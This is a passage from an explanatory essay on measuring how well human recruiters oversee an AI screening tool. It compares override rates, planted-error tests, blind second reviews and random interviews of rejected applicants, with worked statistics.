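| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| The recruiter in the first example | 52 | 24 | 28 | 84 |
| A skilled recruiter | 52 | 48 | 4 | 36 |
| Someone who overrides at random | 52 | 4 | 48 | 124 |

Three of these reviewers have the same override rate of 5.2 per cent, but their errors range from 36 to 124. The bail study found the same pattern in practice. Judges who did better than the tool overrode it at a similar rate to judges who did worse. A target for overrides would do harm, because the easiest way for a busy recruiter to meet it is to change some decisions at random.

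A low override rate can also mean that the tool makes few errors. If a tool makes five errors in 1,000 cases, a perfect reviewer will override it only five times. Anyone interpreting the rate therefore needs to know the tool's error rate and to see the reasons for a sample of both overrides and agreements.

Planted errors measure an overseer's attention more directly, and an inspector could also use them to test compliance with the AI Act. The share that the recruiter catches estimates c. To estimate w, the employer also needs applications whose scores it knows to be right, because otherwise a recruiter who rejected every score would appear perfect. The applications should be fictitious, or the employer should correct the results before anyone receives a letter, so that the test harms no real applicant.

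Such a test has to be fairly large. If a recruiter catches six of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 54 per cent. If she wrongly changes three of 100 right answers, the true share could be below 1 per cent or above 8. In the first example, oversight helps only if that share is below about 2.6 per cent, so 100 cases are too few to show whether it does. Pooling several recruiters' results would give a clearer answer about the process, though not about any one of them. Planted errors must also resemble the tool's real ones, because an obvious error, such as a birth year of 1890, is much easier to notice than a plausible wrong date.

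Sampling finished decisions tests oversight without introducing artificial errors. A second recruiter could reassess 100 applications without seeing the score or the first decision. If she often reaches a different result, something is wrong, though the fault may be in her own judgement. Records of how long each file stayed open can identify reviews that were too short to be genuine, but a long time doesn't prove that the recruiter was reviewing the file.

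None of these checks shows whether the rejected applicants would have been good at the job. To find out, the employer would have to consider some of them further. Suppose it interviews 50 of the 950 at random, without telling the interviewers their scores, and finds five it would gladly have hired. That suggests about 95 such people among the 950, though with such a small sample the true number could be anywhere from 30 to 200. The interviews would take perhaps a week, and the employer would learn more from them about its tool and its recruiter than from a year of override rates.
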